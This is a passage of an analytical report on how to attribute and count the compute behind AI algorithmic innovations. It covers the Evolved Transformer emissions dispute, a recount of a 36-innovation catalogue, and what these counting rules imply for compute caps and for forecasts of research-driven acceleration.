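The like-for-like fall is from $1.47 billion to $0.6 billion, or 59%. The study's summary instead compares the $599 million with $1.44 billion, which is an average for drugs that were the first to act on their target.

This choice affects the comparison the study aimed to make between public spending and the industry's own. An earlier estimate put industry spending at an average of $1.5 billion per drug before the cost of capital. The undivided NIH figure is almost the same, while the shared figure is about 40% as large. Either is reasonable, depending on the purpose. The undivided figure shows roughly how much public research preceded a drug, while the shared figure avoids counting the same research several times when the costs of different drugs are added together.

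The shared figure also has the defect of equal sharing. For illustration, if companies developed more drugs for the same targets and the average rose to four per target, the NIH total would fall to $463 million per drug even if NIH spending did not change. The average also hides large differences between targets, since a newly discovered target may have only one approved drug so far.

### The Evolved Transformer dispute

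The best-known argument in AI over how to count shared research work began with an estimate of carbon emissions. Google researchers had used an automated search to find the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient version of the Transformer. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that the search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times its figure for a car over its lifetime, including fuel. The paper's table listed the search under "Training one model", next to 192 pounds for an ordinary big Transformer.

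Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's true emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than Strubell and colleagues had estimated. They worked mostly at Google and included the developers of the search, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also had access to the actual measurements. The search had tried 15,000 candidate models over 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that each step used the big Transformer and a full-sized batch of data. The search used the smaller base model and an eighth of the batch, which accounts for a factor of 18.7. The remaining factor of about five came from differences in the chips and the data centre.

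Only the factor of 18.7 matters for a count of operations, because a more efficient chip still has to perform the same arithmetic. Strubell and colleagues got the machine time almost exactly right, giving 32,623 hours on Google's TPU v2 chips, compared with 32,633 from Patterson and colleagues. But they had no power data for those chips, so they based the emissions on graphics processors instead, which introduced the error. Patterson and colleagues accept that the original paper scattered the necessary details over several sections. If it had reported a total in FLOP, there would have been much less to dispute.

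The disagreement about how to allocate the search's footprint is separate from how that footprint is calculated. According to Patterson and colleagues, the popular press had reported the footprint of the whole search as that of training a single model. They replied that developers run such a search once for each combination of problem area and set of possible designs, and anyone can then use the result. They compared it to optimising an LED bulb through simulation on a supercomputer, and said it would be wrong to add the simulation's whole footprint to that of every bulb.

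Their own figures show how much this matters. The search took 2.91 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 280 times as much as one training run of the Evolved Transformer (1.03 × 10¹⁹). A big Transformer of similar accuracy took 1.61 × 10¹⁹, so each run with the new design saved 5.8 × 10¹⁸, and about 500 runs of that size would repay the search. (The number of runs is a new calculation.)

Using the Evolved Transformer in a single large model could also save more emissions than the search produced. Patterson and colleagues estimate that it avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions for Meena, a Google chatbot, which is 15 times what the search emitted. This may be an overestimate. If Meena saved the same 25% of energy that they report for translation, the saving would be about 32 tonnes, or ten times the search's emissions.

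Patterson and colleagues are right that nobody should attribute all the compute from the Evolved Transformer search to every model that uses the architecture. However, a catalogue of innovations lists the architecture itself, not each model that uses it. Researchers found the architecture through that search, so all of the search's compute counts toward the innovation's own compute, however many people later used the result.

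### Shares by use

Equal sharing would charge Meena and a student's small translation model the same amount for the search. Dividing the compute by how much each one uses the result seems fairer:

Tᵢ = Σ cₐ × uᵢₐ/Uₐ, summed over i itself and all its ancestors

Here uᵢₐ is how much i uses a, and Uₐ is the total use of a. If every user counts equally, this becomes equal sharing.

The result depends on how we measure use. If we measure it by the compute in each project's experiments, load balancing accounts for 2.76 of the 121.76 units that the two later projects in the chain used, so it is assigned only 2.7 of DeepSeekMoE's 119 units. Its total is then 5.5 units, compared with 62.3 under equal sharing. If we also counted the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 as a use of DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek-V3 would be assigned about 96% of DeepSeekMoE's compute, leaving very little for the research projects. Both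 ways of measuring use are defensible, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to settle disputes.

Choosing a large enough group of users can also easily make each user's share look tiny. Patterson and colleagues divide the training emissions of GShard-600B, a translation model, among 2 billion people and conclude that each person's share is smaller than the footprint of a text message. The 2 billion includes everyone who could use the model, whether or not they did. They also mention that developers had copied the code for EfficientNet and a related design more than 4,000 times on GitHub. This shows interest, but someone can copy code and never train anything with it. Dividing by use works best when one organisation keeps records of every training run that uses a design.

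### Redoing the work today

Redoing cost ignores what earlier researchers spent and asks how much compute the innovation would take now. Existing knowledge is free:

Tᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) + Σ rₐ(t), summed over the needed artefacts that a new team cannot obtain

Here r(t) is the compute each piece of work would take at date t. The team may read everything published by then except the innovation itself, since copying a known method takes almost no compute. Ideas from ancestors add nothing to r(t), but an unreleased checkpoint might add a lot.

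For load balancing, a team today could read about DeepSeekMoE but would still need to train some models with it. The original 2.76 already includes that training, so it is a reasonable first estimate, though some experiments may have been unreported or larger than necessary. This rule suits an engineer or regulator who starts from the present. It does not measure the compute historically used, because it would give the same answer if the predecessor research had used a thousand times as much.

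Rules that divide past compute are attributional, a term from life cycle assessment, the standard method for estimating a product's environmental impact. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* contrasts this approach with a consequential one, which predicts the effects of introducing a product. Estimating the compute needed to redo a discovery is closer to the consequential approach. It is also harder to check, because researchers rarely repeat a discovery just to measure the compute.

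Architecture searches come closest to a test. *Primer* (2021) reports a search that found a better design than the Evolved Transformer and took 1,145.8 days of TPU v2 time, 16% less than the earlier search's 1,360 days. However, the Primer search was for language modelling instead of translation, so it did not repeat the earlier one. Patterson and colleagues calculate that rerunning the Evolved Transformer search in a cleaner data centre would cut its emissions from 3.2 tonnes to 0.6, but the number of operations would stay the same, so the drop in emissions is not evidence about the FLOP needed to redo the work.

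If we applied the threefold yearly fall in training compute, load balancing would be at about 0.3 two years after publication. But that rate describes training with known methods, not the search for new ones.

### Depreciating old research

The last rule keeps the ancestors but reduces their weight with age:

Tᵢ = cᵢ + Σ cₐ × (1 − d)^y

where d is the yearly rate of depreciation and y is the number of years between ancestor a and innovation i. The idea is that research goes out of date. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) names the Evolved Transformer as the best model of its kind in 2019, about 1.3 times faster than the original Transformer at the same quality. By 2021 the best was Primer, at 4.2 times. It seems odd to carry the older search forward at full weight once a better design has replaced it, and a gradual decline is less arbitrary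 than a fixed cutoff date.

Choosing d is difficult. A high rate may suit the Evolved Transformer, but it would be badly wrong for the original Transformer, which later designs still build on. For load balancing, the choice has only a moderate effect because DeepSeekMoE was less than eight months old. New calculations give a total of 106 at 20% a year and about 80 at 50%. As under full inclusion, the totals don't add up to the compute used, though here some compute may go uncounted instead of being counted twice.

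Economists often adjust in the opposite direction. Galkina Cleary and colleagues give older spending more weight because the money could have earned a return in the meantime. Their figure of $599 million per drug rises to $711 million at a discount rate of 3% a year and to $911 million at 7%. One could make a similar case for compute. Barnett cites an estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, so an operation cost more in 2017 than in 2024. With this adjustment, the Transformer's 0.04 would count as about 0.26 by the time of the load-balancing paper.

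Old compute should therefore count for less if the total is meant to reflect how useful the research still is, and for more if it is meant to reflect what the research cost at the time. A total in FLOP counts operations and measures neither, so it seems better not to weight operations by age. The component test already excludes any ancestor that a later design has completely replaced.

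## How the totals change: a recount of 36 innovations

Counting each innovation in Barnett's catalogue once gives a total of about 1.49 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That covers 27 innovations, because the other nine took negligible FLOP, and it adds nothing for predecessors that lack an entry of their own. (This total and the sums, ratios and fitted lines below are new arithmetic on published figures.)

| Published | Entries with non-negligible FLOP | Total FLOP | Share |
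|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | 10 | 7.5 × 10²² | 5% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 12% |
| 2023 | 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 8% |
| 2024 | 8 | 1.11 × 10²⁴ | 75% |
| All | 27 | 1.49 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

Three quarters of the total comes from 2024. Growth explains much of this. At Barnett's growth rate of 2.53-fold a year, and with the same number of innovations each year, the latest year would account for about 60% of the cumulative total. The actual share is higher partly because Barnett worked backwards from two models released in 2024.

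The total also depends on a small number of entries. Two entries for multi-token prediction, one for the original paper and one for DeepSeek's version, make up 38% of it. The 13 smallest entries add up to 1.0 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1%.

The larger of these two, at 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, is quite uncertain because *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) reports about 500,000 GPU hours on a mixture of A100 and H100 chips without giving the split. The H100's peak speed is about three times the A100's (989 TFLOP/s against 312). An equal split at 33% utilisation gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly Barnett's figure. At the same utilisation, the result would be 1.9 × 10²³ if every chip were an A100 and 5.9 × 10²³ if every chip were an H100. Depending on the split, the catalogue total could be anywhere between 1.3 and 1.7 × 10²⁴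 FLOP.

### Compared with two final runs

The whole catalogue amounts to 45% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, which was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is 4% of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that pretraining, which agrees with the 6ND formula for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

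It is more informative to compare each model with the innovations it used. The 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 took 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a third of its pretraining compute. The 24 in Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10²³, or 1%. (Five innovations appear in both lists, but together they took only 1.6 × 10²⁰.)

This doesn't show that Meta did less research than DeepSeek. Meta kept a standard Transformer with minor changes and attributed its gains mainly to better data and larger-scale training, and a catalogue of published methods includes little of the work on data. For example, Meta judged small datasets by training a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion more tokens, with 30% of the mix coming from the new dataset. Each test takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, as much as Barnett's entire entry for grouped-query attention.

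Some of DeepSeek's published experiments are also missing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a test of auxiliary-loss-free load balancing on two pairs of models. Each smaller model had 2.4 billion active parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and each larger model had 20.9 billion and trained on 578 billion. By the 6ND formula, the four runs took 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 66 times Barnett's entry for load balancing, which covers only the earlier paper that introduced the method.

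DeepSeek also compared 8-bit training with a 16-bit baseline at two similar model sizes, for about a trillion tokens. If all four models trained for that long, they used another 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Both sets of runs seem to belong in the catalogue, because they tested methods that DeepSeek then used, and Barnett gave DeepSeek's validation of fill-in-the-middle training its own entry. Adding them would raise the total by 31%, to about 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

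### Multi-token prediction with its ancestors

A language model normally learns to predict the next token. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models to predict several future tokens at once, using separate output heads on top of a shared network. In DeepSeek's version, a small extra module predicts one further token after the main model's prediction, instead of in parallel with it. The module can be discarded after training.

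DeepSeek tested this by training two pairs of models, each pair with and without the extra module. The inputs are again public, so we can check Barnett's figure:

2 × 6 × (2.4 × 10⁹ × 1.33 × 10¹² + 20.9 × 10⁹ × 540 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP

This matches his entry but is slightly too low, because the parameter counts leave out the extra module. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that the module adds training time and that DeepSeek's comparison does not address this. The correction is probably only a few percent, since the module contains a single Transformer block.

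The obvious ancestor is the earlier multi-token paper, which DeepSeek credits as its inspiration. Including all of that paper's compute brings the total to 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times DeepSeek's own compute. The next step is to add the catalogued parts of the models in which DeepSeek tested the method.

| Work included | Own compute (10²³ FLOP) | Running total (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
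| DeepSeek's multi-token experiments | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Earlier multi-token paper | 3.85 | 5.59 |
| Multi-head latent attention (compresses stored keys and values) | 1.56 | 7.15 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1.19 | 8.34 |
| Auxiliary-loss-free load balancing | 0.03 | 8.37 |
| Transformer, rotary position embedding, RMSNorm, AdamW and byte-pair encoding | 0.003 | 8.37 |

The full count is about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4.8 times the innovation's own compute. It includes DeepSeek's new load balancing on the assumption that the test models used it. This is not certain, but removing it would hardly change the result.

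The two large architecture entries are harder to justify. Gloeckle and colleagues had already shown that multi-token prediction brings gains without latent attention or a mixture of experts. A historian of DeepSeek-V3 might include both, since DeepSeek developed its version of the method in a system that used them. Someone asking what the method needed should probably leave them out, which gives a total near 5.6 × 10²³.

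Even the earlier multi-token paper, by Gloeckle and colleagues, may not have been necessary. It cites Qi and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that predicting several tokens encourages a model to plan ahead. DeepSeek's smaller pair of models took 3.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, and the one with multi-token prediction scored higher on eight of ten benchmarks. A team with the 2020 idea and that much compute could have found some evidence that the method worked.

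But DeepSeek might not have thought the experiment worth running. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that multi-token prediction made the small ones worse at coding and the large ones better. They suggest that this is why researchers had largely overlooked the method. Their experiments gave DeepSeek a reason to try the method at a larger scale, so I would include them in the main total.

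The catalogue has no entry for the research by Qi and colleagues. A line fitted to Barnett's data puts a typical innovation from early 2020 at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Individual innovations can be far from the line, but even 100 times that amount would add only 7% to the full count.

### A formula for a steady chain

Multi-token prediction is one case, and working out ancestors for all 36 innovations would require hundreds of similar judgements. The earlier illustration of an endless chain of ancestors can give some idea of what to expect, once we turn it into a general formula. Suppose that each innovation has one direct ancestor, one year older, and that own compute grows by a factor of g each year. Under full inclusion, an innovation with own compute c then has the total

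T = c × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = c / (1 − 1/g)

Barnett estimates a growth rate of 2.53, with an interval from 1.86 to 3.38. The central estimate gives a multiplier of 1.65, while the low end gives 2.2 and the high end gives 1.4. Slower growth makes the multiplier larger because it means older work used more compute relative to the new work.

For k separate ancestors at each step, each s years older than the work that uses it, the formula becomes

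T = c / (1 − k/gˢ)

which holds only while k is smaller than gˢ.

| Direct ancestors at each step | Multiplier after 5 years | After 10 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 30 | None |

(The table uses the central growth rate and one year between steps.)

With three ancestors, each earlier generation takes more compute in total than the next, so the sum depends entirely on how far back one goes. The result for two ancestors is also sensitive to the choice of value within Barnett's interval, since the multiplier has no limit at the low end but settles at 2.4 at the high end.

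The formula also assumes that no two branches share an ancestor. If each work had three direct ancestors, the tenth generation back would then contain 59,049 different works. Real lineages overlap, so their totals grow much more slowly.

Most of the other assumptions fail for multi-token prediction. The earlier multi-token paper came out only eight months before DeepSeek's version. The earlier paper would have taken about 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP if it had followed the trend, but it took about four times that, and more than twice as much as DeepSeek's version. Latent attention and DeepSeekMoE are also from 2024. The five older ancestors in the table, published between 2015 and 2021, contribute less than 0.05% of the total.

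Its multiplier equals the two-ancestor limit of 4.8, but for a different reason. In the model, compute builds up over many generations, whereas here almost all of it comes from three large projects in the same year. A one-year cutoff would therefore give nearly the same result as no cutoff.

### Higher totals with the same growth

Even a large correction for predecessors may have no effect on the growth rate. If every total is m times the innovation's own compute, then next year's total divided by this year's is

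(m × c₂) / (m × c₁) = c₂ / c₁

and m cancels. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up without getting steeper. In the one-ancestor model, every innovation takes 1.65 times as much compute as before, but the growth rate is still 2.53.

The growth rate changes only if the multiplier rises or falls over time. Multi-token prediction has a multiplier of 4.8 when all the ancestors in its table are included. The Transformer, published seven and a half years earlier, has a multiplier of 1.2 when only byte-pair encoding is added. A steady rise between those two values would increase the growth rate from 2.53 to about 3.0. But adding one GNMT training run to the Transformer's total raises its multiplier to 4.7, which leaves the growth rate at almost exactly 2.53. Two innovations cannot establish a trend, but the example shows that how old ancestors are counted can affect growth more than how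 new ones are counted.

We can also apply an extreme rule that counts every earlier entry in the catalogue as an ancestor of every later one. An ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms of Barnett's 27 figures gives a growth rate of 2.56 for own compute, close to his 2.53. Adding the compute of all earlier entries to each figure raises the rate to 3.2, still inside his published interval.

The extreme rule affects levels much more than growth, and small innovations most. FlashAttention's total rises from 6.2 × 10²⁰ to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of 290. The earlier multi-token paper's total was already large and rises only by a factor of 2.3. Adding up all 27 new totals would give 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eight times the compute in the catalogue, because the sum counts the same experiments repeatedly.

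This exercise does not set an upper limit on the growth rate, because a rule that gave many ancestors to recent innovations and none to old ones would produce faster growth. The fitted rate of 3.2 also largely reflects growth in the early years. Tensor parallelism (a way to split a model's layers across chips) used 7.0 × 10²² FLOP in September 2019 and raised every later total by that amount. From then until December 2024, the totals under this rule grew only about 1.8-fold a year.

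Counting predecessors can also change which innovations have negligible totals. PTD-P, a 2021 method, combines tensor parallelism with two other ways of dividing training across chips. By Barnett's count, its developers used negligible FLOP, so it isn't included in his growth estimate. Counting tensor parallelism as a predecessor would raise its total to at least 7.0 × 10²² FLOP, higher than two thirds of the entries he did use. Whether that total makes sense depends on how much of the tensor-parallelism compute went into large demonstration models rather than the technique itself.

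### Compared with one laboratory's spending

As a rough comparison, the catalogue is small next to OpenAI's research budget. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. That estimate looks plausible because TechSpot later reported $7.81 billion in total research and development expenses for that year, which would leave about $2.8 billion for salaries and everything else.

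Rearranging the cost formula that Denain and Wu used converts this spending into operations. The chip speed and the ranges for price and pretraining utilisation in the table come from their study.

| Price per GPU hour | Utilisation | OpenAI's 2024 compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 15% | 8.9 × 10²⁶ | 600 |
| $2.00 | 25% | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 1,500 |
| $1.50 | 35% | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 2,800 |

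One company's research and development therefore used roughly a thousand times as much compute in one year as all 36 innovations, which took researchers around the world a decade. Research probably runs at lower utilisation than pretraining, but even at 5% utilisation and $3 an hour, the company would have used about 200 times as much.

Counting unreported experiments would close some of the gap. Multiplying the whole catalogue's compute by the ratios for Moshi and the physics paper (about 7 and 10) gives between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though this is a large extrapolation from two projects. The middle estimate for OpenAI is still at least 150 times larger.

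The two figures cover very different things, so we can't conclude that Barnett underestimated each innovation by a factor of hundreds. OpenAI's spending includes final training runs, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, the video generator Sora and models that the company never released. Barnett covers only published experiments on pretraining methods. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o alone took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 7 to 34 times the total for the entire catalogue, and that run was meant to produce a model.

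OpenAI has not published the share of the budget that went into finding better pretraining methods, and Epoch AI could not even separate the company's training compute from its research compute. If the share was 1%, OpenAI used about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on finding these methods in 2024, or 15 times the catalogue's total. If it was 10%, OpenAI used 150 times the total. The budget also doesn't show how many methods the research produced, so it can't be used to estimate the compute per innovation.

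## What the choice of method does to conclusions about caps and forecasts

Barnett built his catalogue partly to test whether compute caps would slow algorithmic progress. For each possible cap, he counted the innovations whose own compute or hardware fell below it. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a hardware cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that only very tight caps would slow progress dramatically, and that regulators who want this would probably need other measures too, such as legal frameworks.

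He also extends the trend to 2028, when the median innovation with non-negligible FLOP would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the median hardware capacity would be about a million TFLOP/s, or roughly 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than the levels used to train the leading models of 2025. He infers that US-led export controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

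The hardware result has thinner support than the FLOP result, because only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware figure. Eight H100s provide about 8,000 TFLOP/s, and 14 of the 23 are at or below that level. Ten of the 13 entries without a figure took more than 10²² FLOP, so their developers probably used more than eight chips. If those ten fail and the other three pass, the cap allows 17 of 36, which is still about half. (Counts, sums and conversions from here on are new arithmetic on published figures unless the text names a source for them.)

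Barnett points out that researchers under a hardware cap could also run their chips for longer. At 35% utilisation, eight H100s would perform 8.7 × 10²² FLOP in a year, enough for 20 of the 27 entries with non-negligible FLOP. The cap would therefore delay a method that needs many operations, like multi-token prediction, but could block one that needs many chips at once, like ZeRO. A FLOP budget that resets would also delay projects. If a laboratory had 10²¹ FLOP a month and could continue a project from one month to the next, it could finish the load-balancing experiments in three months, but DeepSeekMoE would take about ten years.

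### Why a cap should not be compared with a lineage total

A lineage total can exceed a cap even if everyone complied, because different laboratories can develop the ancestors under separate budgets. For example, 15 innovations in the catalogue each took a measurable amount of compute below 10²² FLOP, and together they took 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. A design that used all 15 would have a lineage total almost twice a cap of 10²² FLOP per project, but the cap would not have stopped any of them.

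The better test looks for the largest single project that the innovation needed. If B is the cap, the innovation passes when

max(cᵢ, cₐ for every necessary ancestor a) ≤ B

where cᵢ is the innovation's own compute and cₐ is an ancestor's. Of two interchangeable ancestors, only the one that needs less compute has to pass, and ancestors published before the cap took effect drop out. The test is stricter than it should be, because the published figures measure compute used rather than compute required.

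Adding projects together makes sense when one actor carried them out in the same period. DeepSeek published five of the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 during 2024, and they took 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total. An annual cap of 2 × 10²³ FLOP per company would have allowed any one of the five but not all of them (assuming that DeepSeek also ran the experiments in 2024). The total counted against this cap includes all of the company's projects from that year, whether or not they build on each other, and excludes predecessor projects from other laboratories.

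### A cap of 10²² FLOP per project

If we count only each innovation's own compute, 24 of the 36 innovations fall under a cap of 10²² FLOP. These are the nine with negligible FLOP and the 15 just mentioned. The next entry, a change to how models represent word positions in long texts, exceeds the cap by only 1%, so its developers could surely have stayed under it.

Two of the innovations that fail, DeepSeekMoE (1.19 × 10²³ FLOP) and tensor parallelism (6.98 × 10²² FLOP), may be ancestors of innovations that pass. If both were necessary for their descendants, the cap would also have prevented auxiliary-loss-free load balancing, PTD-P and sequence parallelism, leaving 21 innovations that pass. How much weight to put on that number depends on how strong the three dependencies are.

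PTD-P depends on tensor parallelism, one of the three methods it combines. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi et al., 2021) used the partitioning from Nvidia's earlier Megatron system to split each layer across the chips within a server, and then split the sequence of layers across servers.

The case for sequence parallelism is a little weaker. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, introduced it together with selective activation recomputation, which saves memory by recomputing only some intermediate results. They report that the two techniques, "in conjunction with tensor parallelism", almost remove the need for recomputation, but this doesn't show that both would be useless without tensor parallelism. Barnett gives the pair a single entry, so the entry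 could partly survive.

Load balancing has the weakest dependency, because its rule doesn't use the features specific to DeepSeekMoE. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues also scored the experts with a different function from the original DeepSeekMoE's, and they tested the original function separately. This is further evidence that the method doesn't depend on one exact design, although they didn't test it on an older design.

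The remaining innovations may have other dependencies. Grouped-query attention, for instance, is under the cap if only its own compute is counted, but it started from a T5 checkpoint that took about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is over the cap.

### Could researchers have tested tensor parallelism with less compute?

The figure for tensor parallelism is probably far above what the technique needed. It splits the multiplication inside a layer across several chips without changing the result. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, begin with a layer that computes

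Y = GeLU(XA)

where X is the input, A is a matrix of parameters and GeLU is a function applied to each number separately. They split A by columns into A₁ and A₂. One chip computes GeLU(XA₁) and another computes GeLU(XA₂), and the two results side by side are exactly Y. They split the next matrix by rows, so each chip can continue with its own half, and the chips only need to add their outputs together at the end. Attention is even easier to divide, because its heads already work independently. Each Transformer layer then needs two of these exchanges between chips on the forward pass and two on the backward pass, which take only a few lines of extra code.

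A team can check that the split layer works by comparing its output with that of one chip, and check that it is fast by running it on many chips for a short time. Shoeybi and colleagues sustained 15.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 512 chips. An hour at that rate uses 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of Barnett's figure for the paper.

Most of the compute went into training full models to show that larger ones perform better. The largest had 8.3 billion parameters and trained for 300,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. By the 6ND formula, that run took 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, so even it would have fitted under the cap. Some of the other runs supported the finding that large models similar to BERT (a language model that reads text in both directions) get worse with size unless the normalisation step is moved. That finding required training, but PTD-P and sequence parallelism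 don't depend on that finding.

The disagreement over discovery and validation matters less than usual here because tensor parallelism, by construction, gives the same result as training without it. One could still argue that nobody would have adopted it without seeing a large model trained with it. Losing PTD-P would also do little harm if the cap covers all training. A cap of 10²² FLOP allows a model of about 9 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. According to Narayanan and colleagues, tensor parallelism alone works well up to about 20 billion parameters on a server with eight A100 chips, and PTD-P is for larger models.

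| Treatment of a 10²² FLOP cap | Innovations allowed, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Own compute only | 24 |
| DeepSeekMoE necessary for load balancing | 23 |
| Tensor parallelism necessary, at its published compute | 22 |
| Both necessary, at their published compute | 21 |
| Tensor parallelism tested with short runs, DeepSeekMoE not necessary | 25 |
| Own compute multiplied by 7 for unreported experiments | 19 |
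| Own compute multiplied by 10 for unreported experiments | 18 |

The count rises to 25 in the fifth row because tensor parallelism itself now passes. The evidence favours this row over the fourth, so adding ancestors weakens Barnett's conclusion only slightly at this cap.

Unreported experiments could have a larger effect. They count toward the same cap as the reported ones because they belong to the same project and period. The multipliers of 7 and 10 come from Moshi and the physics paper, and both are weakly supported. But if ratios of that size are typical, the median innovation would reach 10²⁴ FLOP two to two and a half years earlier than on Barnett's trend, around 2026 instead of 2028.

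Counting tensor parallelism as an ancestor of PTD-P and sequence parallelism makes no difference under a hardware cap of eight H100s. PTD-P used 479,232 TFLOP/s and sequence parallelism used 349,440, so both are far over the cap on their own. Both figures are also well above the 64,000 used for tensor parallelism.

### Research compute and accumulated knowledge

The counts above treat a cap as a filter on past innovations. A forecast also has to consider how researchers would respond to it, and how much the next discovery depends on compute. Economists usually start from an equation like the one used by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*:

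Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the current quality of algorithms and Ȧ is how fast it is improving. K is the compute researchers use for experiments, L is research labour, and F combines the two into total research effort. The exponent φ describes how much easier or harder new discoveries get as knowledge grows. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work when many people do research at once, and θ is a constant.

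The equation already accounts for predecessors through A. The 2014 attention paper improved the algorithms that researchers had available in 2017, so its effect on the Transformer is part of A^φ. If we also added its compute to K, we would be modeling researchers in 2017 as if they were rerunning the 2014 experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation explicit by distinguishing stocks, which build up over time, from flows, which exist only while someone supplies them. Algorithmic efficiency is a stock. The number of researchers at work and the compute in their experiments determine the flow of new improvements that adds to it. A lineage total mixes past and present research compute, so it doesn't fit either role in the paper's equations.

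The mistake would be harmless if every lineage total were the same multiple of own compute, because a different value of θ would compensate for it. It becomes serious when research compute stops growing, which is what a cap is meant to achieve. In the earlier one-ancestor chain, an innovation with own compute c has a lineage total of 1.65c. If a cap holds own compute at c from then on, each year's innovation still adds the previous one to its lineage, so the total reaches 6.65c after five years. A forecaster who entered these totals as K would see research compute rise fourfold, although experiments were no larger than before. The forecast would then understate the cap's effectiveness.

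A forecaster could use accumulated research compute as a measure of knowledge, but only in place of A, and the current year's experiments would still need a separate term.

The error has a smaller effect on estimates of how productive research has been. Cunningham and colleagues measure the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, which gives

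ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

They use this to ask whether AI systems could accelerate AI progress without any growth in researchers or chips. Progress would accelerate in their model if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They estimate the last term at about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With a return of 1, one more point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. A rough calculation from Anthropic engineers' own reports of how much faster they work with Claude gives about 9% per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening yet, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

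We can test how much a lineage total would change this. The catalogue's own compute grew 2.56-fold a year, or 3.2-fold under the extreme rule that counts every earlier entry as an ancestor. If research effort grew at those rates, the return would be 1.17 with own compute and 0.94 with lineage totals, and the threshold would move from 13% to 16%. Both are above 9%, so the conclusion would stand. (This is only an illustration, since compute per published innovation is not the same thing as total research effort.)

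*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of model to several research sectors. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. This approach comes closest to a lineage graph, because progress in one sector supports progress in another. But the effect of one sector on another depends on how much its technology improves, regardless of how much compute went into the improvement.

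### Would progress stop without more compute?

The effect of a cap depends most on how easily labour can replace compute in F. If researchers can make up for missing chips by designing better experiments, progress could continue under a cap. If testing each idea takes a large experiment, extra researchers would soon run out of useful things to do.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from how much more compute per employee companies use as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is above 1 when labour and compute can easily replace each other and close to zero when each is of little use without the other.

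Their first estimate was 2.58, which suggests easy substitution. They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments near the scale of the leading models:

E = x × research compute / training compute

Here x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two results differ because chips got cheaper relative to wages, while leading models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. Taken literally, the earlier result suggests that researchers could work around a cap on experiments, and the new one suggests that the cap would slow progress almost in proportion.

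In the second version, E doesn't change if a cap halves both research compute and the size of the largest training runs. Laboratories can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because the frontier is lower. If the cap applies to only one country and the frontier keeps moving elsewhere, E falls for researchers under the cap who want to work at that frontier.

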